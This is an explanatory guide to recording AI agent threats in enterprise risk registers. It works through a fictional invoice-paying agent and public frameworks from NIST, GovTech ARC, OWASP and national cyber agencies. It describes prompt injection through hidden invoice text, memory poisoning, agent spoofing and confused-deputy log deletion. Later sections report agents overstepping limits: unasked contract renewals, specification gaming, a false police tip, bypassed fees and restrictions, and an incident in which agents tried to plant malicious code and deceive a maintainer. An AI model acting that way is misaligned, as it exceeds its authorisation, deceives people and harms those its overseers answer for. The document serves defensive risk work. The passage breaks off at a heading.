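# Recording the threats of autonomous AI agents in enterprise risk registers

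## What is a risk register, and what changes when software chooses its own actions?

An enterprise risk register is an organisation's list of what could go wrong, how likely and how harmful each event would be, who is responsible for it and what that person is doing about it. Companies and public bodies keep registers for all kinds of risk, from fire and fraud to staff shortages. Many already have entries for data exposure, where confidential information reaches people who should not have it, and for vendor risk, where harm comes through an outside supplier.

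AI agents, a newer source of risk, are software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out through tools, with little or no human approval of each step. A tool is a function the agent can call to read or change something outside the model, for example to send an email or schedule a payment. Agents add five threats to the list: unauthorised task execution, prompt manipulation, agent spoofing, privilege escalation and unintended workflow chaining.

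### The fields of a register

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management (ERM)* (Quinn, Chua and colleagues, 2025) sets out a register template with twelve fields. It is the current guidance from NIST, the US standards agency, and replaces a 2020 version. The top entry in its example register, for an imaginary organisation, is a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment.

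| Field | What it holds | The ransomware entry |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | A number for referring to the risk | 2 |
| Priority | The entry's rank, as a number or as high, moderate or low | 1 |
| Description | A short account of the event and the harm | An outside attacker's ransomware makes the financial systems unavailable |
| Category | A theme that lets the organisation group similar entries | System and information integrity |
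| Likelihood | The estimated probability of the event, before any new response | 0.9 |
| Impact | The estimated consequences, again before any new response | 0.9 |
| Exposure | Likelihood and impact combined | 80% (high) |
| Response type | Accept, transfer, mitigate or avoid | Mitigate |
| Response cost | The estimated cost of the response | $3.7 million |
| Response description | What the organisation will do | Divide the internal network into segments; improve backup plans |
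| Owner | The person accountable for keeping the risk within the organisation's requirements | A named person, with a named backup |
| Status | The present condition of the entry | Open |

Exposure in the specimen is likelihood multiplied by impact, so the ransomware entry has an exposure of 0.81, which the table rounds to 80%. The theft of a PC from the reception area is nearly as likely, at 0.75, but its impact is only 0.1, so its exposure is 7.5%. This is the lowest of the five entries, and the organisation spends nothing on it. An organisation that can put a price on a loss can multiply that price by the probability to express the exposure in money, though a credible probability is harder to estimate for an AI agent.

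Most of what an organisation can do about a threat falls under the four response types. Accepting a risk means monitoring it without taking further action. Transferring a risk means having someone else bear part of the cost. The specimen organisation, for example, spends $125,000 on insurance against a natural disaster that cuts its communications. Quinn and colleagues point out that some consequences, such as the loss of customers' trust, remain however much the policy pays. Mitigating a risk means applying controls that make the event less likely or less harmful, as when a company encrypts the disks of laptops that hold its designs. Avoiding a risk means making sure the event cannot happen, often by giving up the activity, in which case the cost includes whatever the activity would have earned.

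A large organisation has many registers. The team that runs the payment system keeps one, the finance division merges it with others, and senior leaders see a short ranked list of the risks that matter most to the whole enterprise. The category field is there largely to help with this merging. To keep each row short, the register links to a longer file, the risk detail record, which gives the assumptions behind a score, the people who took part in a decision and the date of the next assessment.

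### Appetite, tolerance and residual risk

An exposure figure means little until somebody compares it with a limit. Leaders set a broad limit called the risk appetite, which is the amount and type of risk they will take to pursue the organisation's objectives. Managers then turn the risk appetite into a risk tolerance, a narrower limit that staff can apply and, where possible, measure.

NIST's *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for ERM* (2025), a companion to the report by Quinn and colleagues, illustrates risk appetite and risk tolerance with the example of a college. The college's leaders expect students to lose some laptops but have no appetite for losing sensitive data. The matching tolerance statement allows up to 10% of the laptops to go missing, provided the college forbids storing sensitive information on them.

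Residual risk is the risk that remains after the organisation has applied its chosen controls. If the college issues its ban, laptops will still disappear, and occasionally one will hold a file that a student should not have saved there. The college has to judge whether it can accept this residual risk.

Staff can accept an exposure that is within the tolerance. If an exposure is too high, they look for controls or a risk transfer that would reduce it. If neither would do so at a reasonable cost, they go back to the managers who set the tolerance, or the organisation avoids the risk altogether. NIST expects avoidance to be rare.

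The likelihood and impact fields normally describe current risk, which is the risk with existing controls in place. Inherent risk, the risk with no controls at all, is mostly theoretical, because almost every organisation already has some controls. For instance, a company that installs an AI agent in its finance department will have had payment controls for years. Its assessors have to work out which of those controls still have any effect when a program makes the payment.

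### What an AI agent consists of

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text that produces new text in response to input. On its own, the model can only produce text. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), lists the parts that developers put around the model. Instructions in ordinary language describe the agent's role and what it should not do. Tools connect the agent to other systems. Memory holds information from earlier steps, earlier jobs or outside sources.

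Permissions determine what the agent's tools can do in each system, for example whether they can only read a database or also change it. The system enforces these permissions by refusing any request they don't allow, whatever the model has produced. This makes them very different from instructions, which are text that the model takes into account but may misread or fail to follow. The two are easy to confuse when filling in a register because both look like limits.

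An agent works in a loop. *SoK* (2026), a survey of ways to attack agents, gives the steps as plan, select a tool, execute, update the state, and repeat. The model reads the task and any other information it has, produces a plan, and names a tool and the details to pass to it. Ordinary software around the model, called the harness, runs the tool and returns the result, which the model reads before choosing the next step. The loop ends when the agent has met its goal, used up its budget or refused to go on. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) notes that the cycle may repeat many times before any final output appears. A person who sees only the output may therefore not know about the dozens of reads and changes that led to it.

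### The invoice agent

An invented example makes this concrete. A company receives several hundred supplier invoices a week and installs an agent to deal with them. The invoice agent has five tools:

- one that reads supplier emails and the invoices attached to them;
- one that looks up purchase orders, the company's own records of what it has agreed to buy;
- one that edits supplier records, including bank details;
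- one that sends email;
- one that schedules payments.

A member of the finance team must approve any payment above £50,000. Below that figure the agent schedules the payment by itself.

Suppose an invoice for £8,400 arrives. The agent reads it and calls a tool to find the purchase order, which is for £7,900. The model might then write to the supplier about the difference, or it might find an earlier message announcing a £500 delivery charge and go ahead with the payment. Nobody at the company wrote a rule for this case, so the model chooses the next step based on what it has read.

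IMDA separates two properties that affect the risk. The action-space is the range of things an agent can do, which depends on its tools and permissions. Autonomy is how much the agent can decide for itself, which depends on its instructions and on how closely people are involved. The invoice agent's five tools determine its action-space. The £50,000 limit restricts its autonomy, but only for large amounts and for one tool. The agent can change a supplier's bank details or write to anyone outside the company without a human seeing it first.

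### An employee, a conventional program and an agent

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for security managers, compares three ways of processing the same invoice. An employee checks it against the purchase order and the supplier's record, notices anything odd, and either proceeds or asks someone. Conventional software applies fixed rules quickly and consistently, and stops when an invoice does not fit them. An agent can interpret the invoice and related letters, choose which of its tools to use, and continue when information is missing.

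On a routine invoice, all three reach the same result. The guide then describes what happens when a subscription to a document-signing service, which invoice processing relies on, is about to lapse. The employee sees that renewing it would be a new commitment and refers the decision to someone more senior. The conventional program has no rule for renewals, so it stops. The agent may infer that renewal helps with the task and try to pay. Even if the supplier is approved and the amount is within the limit, a renewal is a contract, and nobody gave the agent the job of entering into contracts.

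Agents differ more clearly from conventional software than from employees, who also renew subscriptions without asking, and the difference from software matters more for a risk register. When a fixed program meets a case its developers did not foresee, it usually halts, and someone notices the backlog. An agent may find a way to continue, so no backlog forms. The assessor's job also changes, because an analyst can list an agent's tools and permissions but not the order in which the model will use them or its reasons for using them. With a conventional payment program, a patient analyst could read the rules and list every action it will take.

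### The five threats

| Threat | Meaning | With the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised task execution | An agent does something outside the task it has, even if its access permits the action. | Asked to pay the week's approved invoices, it also merges two supplier records that look like duplicates. |
| Prompt manipulation | Someone writes text, which the agent receives or reads, in order to change what the agent does; security researchers speak of prompt injection when the agent treats such text as instructions. | A line in small print on an invoice tells the reader to replace the supplier's bank details, and the agent does so. |
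| Agent spoofing | A person or program passes as a trusted agent, or an agent acts under a false identity. | A fraudster's program uses a stolen credential to send payment requests as the invoice agent. |
| Privilege escalation | An agent, or someone using it, gains or exercises more access than the task or the user should have. | A clerk with no right to edit supplier records asks the agent to make the edit, and it complies. |
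| Unintended workflow chaining | Steps that are each permissible combine into a result that nobody approved. | A supplier bills £90,000 as two invoices of £45,000, and the agent schedules both without anyone approving the total. |

One incident can involve several of these. The line of small print is prompt manipulation, and the change it produces is also unauthorised task execution because it lies outside the agent's task. Separate names are still useful because the remedies differ. Replacing a stolen credential, for example, doesn't help when an agent's task was poorly defined. Some incidents don't need an attacker. The merged supplier records and the two £45,000 payments could both happen with everyone involved acting in good faith.

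### Why the older rows fall short

Many registers will have a row such as "unauthorised access to the payment system". Whoever wrote it probably had in mind an outsider with a stolen password, or an employee whose account has more access than it should. The other fields follow from that assumption. The likelihood is based on the number of phishing emails and suspicious logins, the response is a second login check and a regular review of accounts, and the owner is the head of IT security.

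Suppose a doctored invoice leads the invoice agent to pay £30,000 into a fraudster's account. The agent's credential is valid, the payment system recognises it, and the amount is below the approval limit. The payment goes through even though every control in the row works as designed. OpenAI points out that a credential that gives access to a system does not settle which actions the organisation has approved inside it. The row covers access to the payment system but not what an agent does once it has access.

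Detection is harder for the same reason. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written with cyber agencies from four other countries, describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool connected to the agent, inherits the agent's access, alters contracts and approves payments. These actions appear in the logs as a trusted agent's normal activity, which delays discovery. The case is hypothetical, but it requires only an agent with too much access and one weak component.

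The register may then fail to reflect the loss. There was no unauthorised access, so nobody has grounds to raise the likelihood score in the old row, and the company keeps spending the budget on login security. The head of IT security, who owns the row, may have no say over the tasks the finance team gives its agent.

Other rows, such as employee fraud or mistaken payments, come closer because they cover harm done through valid access, but their controls assume a person. Quinn and colleagues list warning banners and the threat of prosecution among the measures that deter misuse, and neither deters a program. Finance departments also commonly have one person edit a supplier's bank details and another schedule the payment, but the invoice agent has the tools to do both.

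Many enterprises have seen AI agents stray from their task. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that share from a survey by the research firm EMA. The figure counts enterprises rather than incidents, so a company can't use it as a rate in its likelihood field, and it doesn't measure how much harm followed. It is still reason enough to include the subject in the register.

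Organisations can record these risks in their existing register. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to handle agents within their existing security frameworks, and IMDA regards the underlying risks as familiar ones that appear in new places. NIST notes that a similar template would work for any type of risk. The twelve fields can stay the same, but the wording of the description has to change first, because "unauthorised access" does not describe an agent that was authorised to use the payment system and paid the wrong person.

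## How should a threat from an AI agent be written down?

A company that has just installed its first agent may add a row to its register called "AI agent risk". Such a row is hard to act on because it covers a fraudulent payment, a leaked email and a wrongly merged supplier record, which differ in likelihood, in cost and in who could prevent them. Quinn and colleagues find that enterprises commonly treat other complex systems as single sources of risk too, without understanding how the systems' security risks connect with the running of the business.

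### The four parts of a risk scenario

In the NIST guidance, a complete risk scenario has four parts: the source of the uncertainty, the conditions that make the event possible, the resources it affects and the result. Quinn and colleagues give the example of construction work (the source) that severs a fibre-optic cable with no protective conduit (the condition). The data centre loses the cable and its connection (the resources), so the company's financial systems become unavailable (the result). The company can put the cable in a conduit even though it can't stop other people from digging.

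For a cybersecurity risk, the scenario might name an attacker, what the attacker does, the weakness exploited, the assets affected and the harm. The guidance also recommends consistent phrasing across the register, so that every description contains the same elements.

The source is the part of an agent threat that an assessor is most likely to get wrong, because it is tempting to name the agent every time. If a fraudster hides text in an invoice, the source is the fraudster, and the agent's tendency to act on that text is one of the conditions. If the agent merges two supplier records because they look like duplicates, there is no attacker, and the source is the agent's own choice of action. NIST's phrase "source of uncertainty" covers both cases.

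### The ARC rule for register entries

The Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) framework, from the Singapore government's technology agency GovTech, ties each entry to a particular part of the agent. Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, set three conditions for an entry:

- It originates in an element of the system. An element can be a component (the model, its instructions, its tools or its memory), a feature of the design (the way agents connect, their access rights or the monitoring), or a capability, such as making business transactions or changing files.
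- It involves one of three failure modes: agent failure, external manipulation, or the malfunction of a tool or resource.
- It results in at least one of nine hazards. Four concern security: harm to data, to applications, to networks, or to the control of identity and access. Five concern safety: illegal activity, discriminatory content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation, which means the spread of false information.

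GovTech's *Risks of agentic systems* illustrates the failure modes. In its example of agent failure, a customer service agent refunds every complaint to raise its "resolution rate". In its example of external manipulation, an email agent obeys a stranger's instruction to forward a month of messages. In its example of tool malfunction, an outside login service accepts forged credentials, and a shop's agent that relies on the service approves fraudulent purchases.

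The framework's 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards allow 540 combinations, far more than any organisation needs, and many are meaningless. Instructions, for example, can be vague, but they can't malfunction as a tool does. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks supported by academic research or industry cases, and GovTech's own register contains 46. Because the technology is so new, this rule could exclude a real threat that nobody has published yet, so a company would be wise to count its own test results and near misses as evidence too.

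ARC fits some business risks poorly because none of its nine hazards is financial loss. A payment to a fraudster can go under illegal activity, but no hazard describes the harm well if the agent pays a genuine invoice twice by mistake. GovTech presents the hazards as an aid to finding risks and warns against treating them as a complete classification. A company can use ARC to locate the fault and record the cost to the business in NIST's fourth part, the result.

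### Rewriting the vague row

The table rewrites "AI agent risk" for one threat to the invoice agent, adding one part of the scenario at a time.

| What the assessor adds | Description so far | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | AI agent risk | The agent and the event |
| Agent and event | The invoice agent pays money into the wrong account. | The source, since fraud and an honest mistake would both fit |
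| Source | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and the invoice agent pays money into the fraudster's account. | The conditions that let the trick work |
| Conditions | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and because the invoice agent can change bank details and pay up to £50,000 without approval, it pays money into the fraudster's account. | The records affected and the harm to the company |
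| Resources and result | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, and because the invoice agent can change bank details and pay up to £50,000 without approval, it alters a supplier's record and sends the next payment to the fraudster. The company loses up to £50,000 on each payment and still owes the supplier. | Nothing |

The conditions are the most useful part of the finished description because the company controls them. It could take away the tool that edits bank details, or require approval for the first payment to a new account. The description also suggests that the head of accounts payable, whose team pays suppliers, would be a more suitable owner than the head of IT security.

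The entry passes the ARC test because it traces the risk to the agent's capabilities to change files and make transactions, and names a failure mode (external manipulation) and hazards (corrupted data and fraud). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) cites EchoLeak, a real attack that used hidden instructions to extract data through an AI assistant. EchoLeak supports part of the entry because it is evidence that outsiders' text can redirect an agent, though it involved no payment.

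Threats from different sources need separate rows, even if the loss is the same. Suppose a genuine supplier writes about a new bank account and the agent updates the wrong supplier's record. The money again goes to the wrong account, but screening invoices for hidden instructions would not prevent it.

The same method gives a description for each of the five threats.

| Threat | Description for the register | Closest ARC failure mode |
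|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised task execution | The invoice agent, which has the right to edit any supplier record, merges two records that look like duplicates, and one supplier's money goes to another. | Agent failure |
| Prompt manipulation | A fraudster hides instructions in an invoice, with the conditions and losses set out above. | External manipulation |
| Agent spoofing | A fraudster steals a credential that never expires and sends payment requests as the invoice agent, and the company pays for goods it did not order. | External manipulation, loosely |
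| Privilege escalation | A clerk with no right to edit supplier records asks the invoice agent to do it. The editing tool does not check who is asking, and the company loses control over who can change bank details. | Tool malfunction |
| Unintended workflow chaining | A supplier bills £90,000 as two invoices of £45,000. The approval limit applies to each payment separately, so the company pays the whole sum without anyone's approval. | Agent failure, loosely |

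The loose matches come from ARC's definitions. External manipulation means tricking an agent into departing from its intended behaviour, but a fraudster with a stolen credential doesn't need to involve the real agent at all. GovTech's *Baseline Risks* lists agent impersonation under access controls, so an assessor can at least identify the element. With the two £45,000 payments, the agent and its tools work as designed, and the fault is in the approval rule.

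### Two public classifications

A company can invent its own categories, but public ones make it easier to compare a row in the register with published incidents or a supplier's security report. The best-known list for agents is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit community that publishes free security guidance. The list drew on more than 100 contributors, and its entries are coded ASI01 to ASI10 (OWASP, 2025).

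The May 2026 guidance on agents from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other national agencies uses five broader categories. Privilege risks come from excessive access or misuse of an agent's identity. Design and configuration risks come from an insecure set-up, such as one that checks permissions only when the agent starts. Behaviour risks are unexpected actions, whether or not an attacker prompts them. Structural risks come from the links between agents, tools and outside components, which can let one failure spread. Accountability risks arise when nobody can trace what caused an action or tell who is responsible for it.

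Both classifications have different headings from the five threats, so the table matches them by definition.

| Threat | Closest OWASP entry | Other OWASP entries that may apply | Agencies' category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised task execution | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | ASI10, rogue agents, if the agent has departed from its purpose | Behaviour |
| Prompt manipulation | ASI01, agent goal hijack | ASI06, memory and context poisoning, if the agent stores the text and uses it later | Behaviour; structural if the text arrives through a tool |
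| Agent spoofing | ASI07, insecure inter-agent communication | ASI03, if the impostor uses a stolen credential | Privilege; structural if the impostor forges messages between agents |
| Privilege escalation | ASI03, identity and privilege abuse | ASI02, if the agent uses a legitimate tool to cause the harm | Privilege; design and configuration if out-of-date permissions are to blame |
| Unintended workflow chaining | ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation | ASI08, cascading failures, if the fault spreads to other agents or systems | Behaviour; structural if several agents are involved |

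Tool misuse (ASI02) is the closest entry twice because its definition is broad. Microsoft, whose staff helped review the OWASP list, includes both ambiguous instructions and the unsafe chaining of legitimate tools under it. A company that used only the OWASP code would therefore group the merged supplier records with the split invoice.

Three OWASP entries don't appear in the table. ASI04 covers weaknesses in components from outside suppliers, which can lead to any of the five threats. ASI05 covers unexpected code execution, and the invoice agent has no tool for running code. ASI09, human-agent trust exploitation, matters more to this company. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) describes an attacker who corrupts an assistant's memory. The assistant then assures a finance worker that a supplier payment has met the policy requirements, and the worker approves a fraudulent payment. The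 same could happen with the invoice agent's payments above £50,000, so the register shouldn't treat human approval as a guaranteed safeguard.

Accountability has no matching threat either. Poor logs make it harder to find out which agent did what and why, but they don't themselves earn a fraudster money. An assessor can record them as a condition in any of the five descriptions.

The names in the OWASP list changed slightly before publication. One overview slide in the presentation by Sotiropoulos, who co-leads the list, still has "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01, while the launch announcement has "Agent Goal Hijack". A register should therefore include the code and edition as well as the name.

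### Cause, event and consequence

The invoice fraud could have several OWASP codes. The hidden instructions are goal hijack, and the change to the bank details is tool misuse. If a second agent relies on the false record to make further payments, that is also a cascading failure. Several codes can apply because the ten headings describe different stages of an incident. Insecure communication between agents is a weakness that an attacker may never use, goal hijack is an event, and a cascading failure is a way for harm to spread.

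The agencies' categories overlap too. In one of their scenarios, a company gives an agent wide access to its devices so it can install software updates. A malicious employee asks the agent to apply a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs, although the employee is not one of the IT staff allowed to delete them. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners put this under behaviour, but it would fit just as well under privilege, where they discuss the confused deputy, a program with high access that someone with less access persuades to act for them.

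If the register has separate fields for the cause, the event and the consequence, staff don't have to choose between them. The full description already contains all three, but staff can't easily sort a spreadsheet by part of a sentence. For the invoice fraud, the cause is hidden text from an outsider, so the company knows what kind of control to look for. The event is a change of bank details followed by a payment, which staff can search for in the logs. The consequence is a payment to a criminal, which finance can add to its other fraud losses.

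A risk register with a single field for "personal data leak" would not record the cause of a leak, which can affect how severely it is rated. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), a classification from an AI auditing firm, separates each risk from the mechanisms that produce it. A language model may reveal personal data that somebody gave it during use, or it may reproduce personal data from its training. The firm gives the first kind of leak its highest severity score once it occurs in 60% of trials. The threshold for leaks from training is 30%, because the people affected had no chance to know of the exposure.

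The conditions can change the result just as much. Galdon Clavell and colleagues use published tests in which an early version of GPT-4 revealed email addresses in none of the trials when testers gave it no example of a leak, in 51% after one example, and in 84% after three. Those rates are too old to use for a current model, but they show why a likelihood score means little unless the row states the conditions behind it.

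### The extra fields for an agent

NIST's template has twelve fields, and Quinn and colleagues allow an organisation to add others or keep the details in a linked record. An entry for a threat from an AI agent needs six more fields.

| Field | What it holds | The invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identifier | A unique name or number that also appears in the logs | FIN-AGENT-01 |
| Responsible person | The person who sets the agent's task and can switch it off | Head of accounts payable |
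| Tools and permissions | Each tool, and whether it can read or change things | Reads emails, invoices and purchase orders; edits supplier records; sends email; schedules payments |
| Degree of autonomy | What the agent can do without approval | Everything except payments above £50,000 |
| Untrusted inputs | Material that outsiders can write or alter | Supplier emails and invoices |
| Reversibility | Which actions the company can undo, and for how long | It can restore a supplier record and cancel a payment before the bank sends it; it can't take back an email |

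The identifier only helps if the agent has its own identity in the company's systems. If it uses a clerk's account, its payments will look the same as the clerk's in the logs. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend giving each agent its own cryptographic keys and a place in a trusted registry. They also recommend that staff regularly compare this registry with the agents actually running and refuse access to any agent that is not in it. A company needs this inventory of agents as well as its risk register.

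The person responsible for an agent may differ from the risk owner, because one agent may appear in several rows with different owners. The company still needs one person who knows what the agent is for and can stop it.

An assessor should note in the autonomy field whether the payment system enforces each limit or the agent is only instructed to ask first. The agencies advise that the system's designers or operators, never the agent, should decide when an action needs human approval.

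Some untrusted inputs are easy to miss. Invoices and emails are obvious, but the agent may also copy a supplier's comment into the supplier's record. When the agent reads that record a month later, the comment looks like the company's own data, although an outsider wrote it.

The entry should state, for each tool the agent can use, whether its actions can be reversed. The agencies recommend classifying an agent's actions by potential impact, likelihood and reversibility, and requiring approval where a mistake would have serious consequences. It is less clear how well companies can undo an agent's actions in practice, and NIST asked developers, users and researchers about this in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). A company should therefore test its procedure for reversing a payment before it records the payment as reversible.

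It makes sense to put only the identifier in every row about the agent and keep the other five fields in one linked record. Otherwise, when the invoice agent gains a sixth tool, someone has to make the same change in every row and may miss one.

### One register or two?

These rows could go in the register the company already has or in a new one for agents alone. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners favour using existing security frameworks over creating a separate discipline, because AI systems run on the same hardware and networks as other software and face many of the same threats. These frameworks already cover access, monitoring and incident response. The agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents, and that current lists of threats may miss attacks specific to agents.

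Other publications treat agents as a class of their own. ARC's register is for agentic systems only. Galdon Clavell and colleagues make agentic AI one of their ten main categories and argue that the major regulations came before agents were in common use. NIST's draft classification of attacks on AI (2026), open for comment until 18 December 2026, has a separate index for attacks on agentic systems.

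The replies to NIST's request support both positions. According to *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (NIST AI 800-5; Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026), respondents widely agreed that agents present novel security threats and that concerns about these threats hold back adoption. They also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles remain relevant but need adapting.

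The agreement about novelty is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who thought agents pose no unique threats had little reason to reply. NIST had said it was interested in the novel risks of agents, and its first question was which threats are unique to them. The agreement about existing principles deserves more weight, because NIST asked both which current practices are relevant and whether any are unsuitable.

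The respondents' reasons are more informative than their level of agreement. Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, an outside analysis of the replies, reports that respondents treat agents as categorically different from both traditional software and chatbots. The reason they usually give is that agents combine unpredictable reasoning with delegated authority, lasting memory and a series of actions at machine speed. Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Response to CAISI RFI on Agentic Security* (2026), from an industry body for AI developers, points to significant gaps in the guidance on how agents should gain access to tools and how several agents should interact securely. These are good reasons for new descriptions, fields and controls, but they don't require a second register.

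Much of the dispute is about two different kinds of list, the reference list and the register. ARC's 46 risks are a reference list that an assessor can consult when writing rows for the existing register. The agencies recommend identifying threats with OWASP's work on agents, so they do not object to a specialised classification.

A separate enterprise register for AI would make it harder to add up losses. Money the invoice agent sends to a fraudster is as much a fraud loss as money a clerk sends after reading a forged letter. If the agent's losses are only in the AI register, the finance director may underestimate total fraud losses, and if they are in both registers, the company may count them twice. Specialists who run dozens of agents may still want their own working register. That can fit NIST's system of merging registers if they use the common fields and pass their entries up to the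 enterprise register.

Even in a single register, filing the invoice fraud under the category "AI agents" leaves it out of the total for payment fraud. Filing it under "payment fraud" keeps the total right, and staff can still use the agent identifier to find every row that concerns an agent.

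## How does an agent come to carry out a task nobody authorised?

An agent can carry out an unauthorised task while pursuing the one it was given, as when the invoice agent merges two supplier records that look like duplicates. It can do this because its tools and permissions cover more than its task. Hostile text can also divert an agent from its task, but no such text is involved here.

### Capability, permission and authorisation

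An agent's capability is what its tools let it do. Its permissions are what the connected systems allow it to do. Its authorisation is what the organisation has asked it to do, including any conditions. An analyst can look up the tools and permissions in the software's settings, but authorisation is harder to find because people leave much of it unwritten. A finance manager who tells the agent to pay the week's approved invoices doesn't expect it to reorganise the supplier list, but may never have said so.

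| Action | Does the agent have a tool for it? | Will the system accept it? | Is it part of the task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay an approved invoice for £8,400 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pay an approved invoice for £60,000 | Yes | Only after a person approves it | Yes |
| Create a new purchase order | No | Not applicable | No |
| Merge two supplier records | Yes | Yes | No |
| Renew a software subscription for £1,200 | Yes | Yes | No |

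The agent cannot create a purchase order, and a person must approve the £60,000 payment. Nothing in the software stops the merger or the renewal.

Companies could in principle match permissions exactly to the task, but this is difficult because a payment system can check the payee and the amount far more easily than the reason for the payment. Tools also tend to do more than the job they were bought for. The company may have connected the supplier-record tool so that the agent could correct an address, but the same tool can also merge two records. OpenAI warns that approving a familiar service is different from approving every action it offers.

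### The lapsing subscription

In OpenAI's example of the document-signing subscription, each step towards the mistake is reasonable. Some invoices will get stuck without the service, and the price, say £1,200 for a year, is far below £50,000, so the agent buys the subscription.

Every automatic check passes, but nobody has considered whether the company wants another year of the service. The procurement team may be about to switch to a cheaper service, or the lawyers may object to the new terms.

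Many managers would be grateful for the renewal, which cost only £1,200. If everyone is happy with it, nobody reports it, and the agent may reason the same way about a three-year contract for £45,000. A company that wants to learn from such cases has to record them as near misses even when it likes the result.

### Ambiguous instructions

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list ambiguous or poorly defined tasks among the reasons agents depart from what people intended. Suppose the finance manager writes, "Pay this week's invoices and keep the supplier list tidy." The manager uses "tidy" to mean correcting spelling mistakes. The agent finds two records for a company called Harlow Print and merges them, although they belong to two branches with separate bank accounts.

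A list of prohibited actions can fail to prevent an unauthorised task because it omits the action the agent takes. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, ran an automated test that asked a model to invent and perform example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the instructions forbade logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. On 18 July 2026 the model, Claude Haiku 4.5, reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent the police an invented tip.

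Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that a false tip Claude submitted to a website went into the site's spam and never reached investigators. Anthropic says the model seems to have been producing example content, without intending to mislead anyone.

This was an evaluation, and few businesses would ask an agent to make up its own tasks. But a list of prohibitions would have the same weakness in a finance department, because it covers only the actions its author thought of. A list of allowed actions, with everything else referred to a person, handles unforeseen actions better, but someone has to answer the extra referrals.

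### A goal pursued by a shortcut

An agent sometimes follows a clear instruction in a way that defeats the instruction's purpose. Researchers call this specification gaming. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible. Security updates require a restart, so the agent disables them, which makes the system easier to attack.

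The finance manager might ask the invoice agent to raise the share of invoices paid within ten days. Querying an invoice takes time, so the share rises if the agent stops querying them and pays £8,400 against a purchase order for £7,900. The target measures speed, but the company also wants to pay the right amount. Clearer wording would not help, because the agent has understood the target.

Specification gaming is easy to miss, because a manager who watches only the ten-day figure will see an improvement. A second measure, such as the number of payments that finance later has to recover, can reduce the problem. Someone other than the agent needs to supply that measure, or the agent may find a shortcut to it too.

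### Obstacles that the agent works around

On 9 October 2026 Anthropic published a report on cases in which its models met a restriction and neither asked for access nor gave up. Most were forms of what the company calls "persistence", in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts Claude's unintended actions into four groups. Claude ran commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and bypassed limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies.

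Some cases came from evaluations and others from Anthropic's own use of the models, which is closer to what a business might experience. Bot Mutiny describes one internal case in which Claude Mythos 5, while helping a researcher with a statistics project, queried a state agency's database without paying the fee. A company whose agent did this could face a bill or a legal complaint, even though the employee had asked only for statistics.

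Anthropic, the developer, judges that the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact, but the people affected may disagree. Philadelphia's police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the false tip unacceptable.

A more serious case comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise in which agents had to solve a challenge on a simulated network. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents in 10 of the runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and to deceive a volunteer maintainer into accepting it, but the maintainer refused. The institute has found no resulting real-world harm.

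The institute's figures and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) show that the actions were concentrated in one model.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, from OpenAI | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

A company should not read nine in 43 as the chance that its own agent will misbehave. The testers had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off filters that normally block misuse. The runs were also not independent, since later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

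The exercise was hard, and in some runs a faulty prompt made it appear impossible for the agent to succeed within the rules. UK AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules, but that this is only part of the explanation, because in some runs the agent had the instructions it needed and still went out of bounds. The finance manager can create a similar situation by telling the invoice agent to pay every invoice by Friday when six of them have no purchase order. Making the task achievable removes one source of pressure, but the agent still needs limits.

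An agent can also cause harm while staying on its assigned task. In earlier and more serious incidents during security tests, Anthropic found that its models kept trying to solve the exercise they had been given throughout, even as they took harmful actions.

### Missing stop conditions

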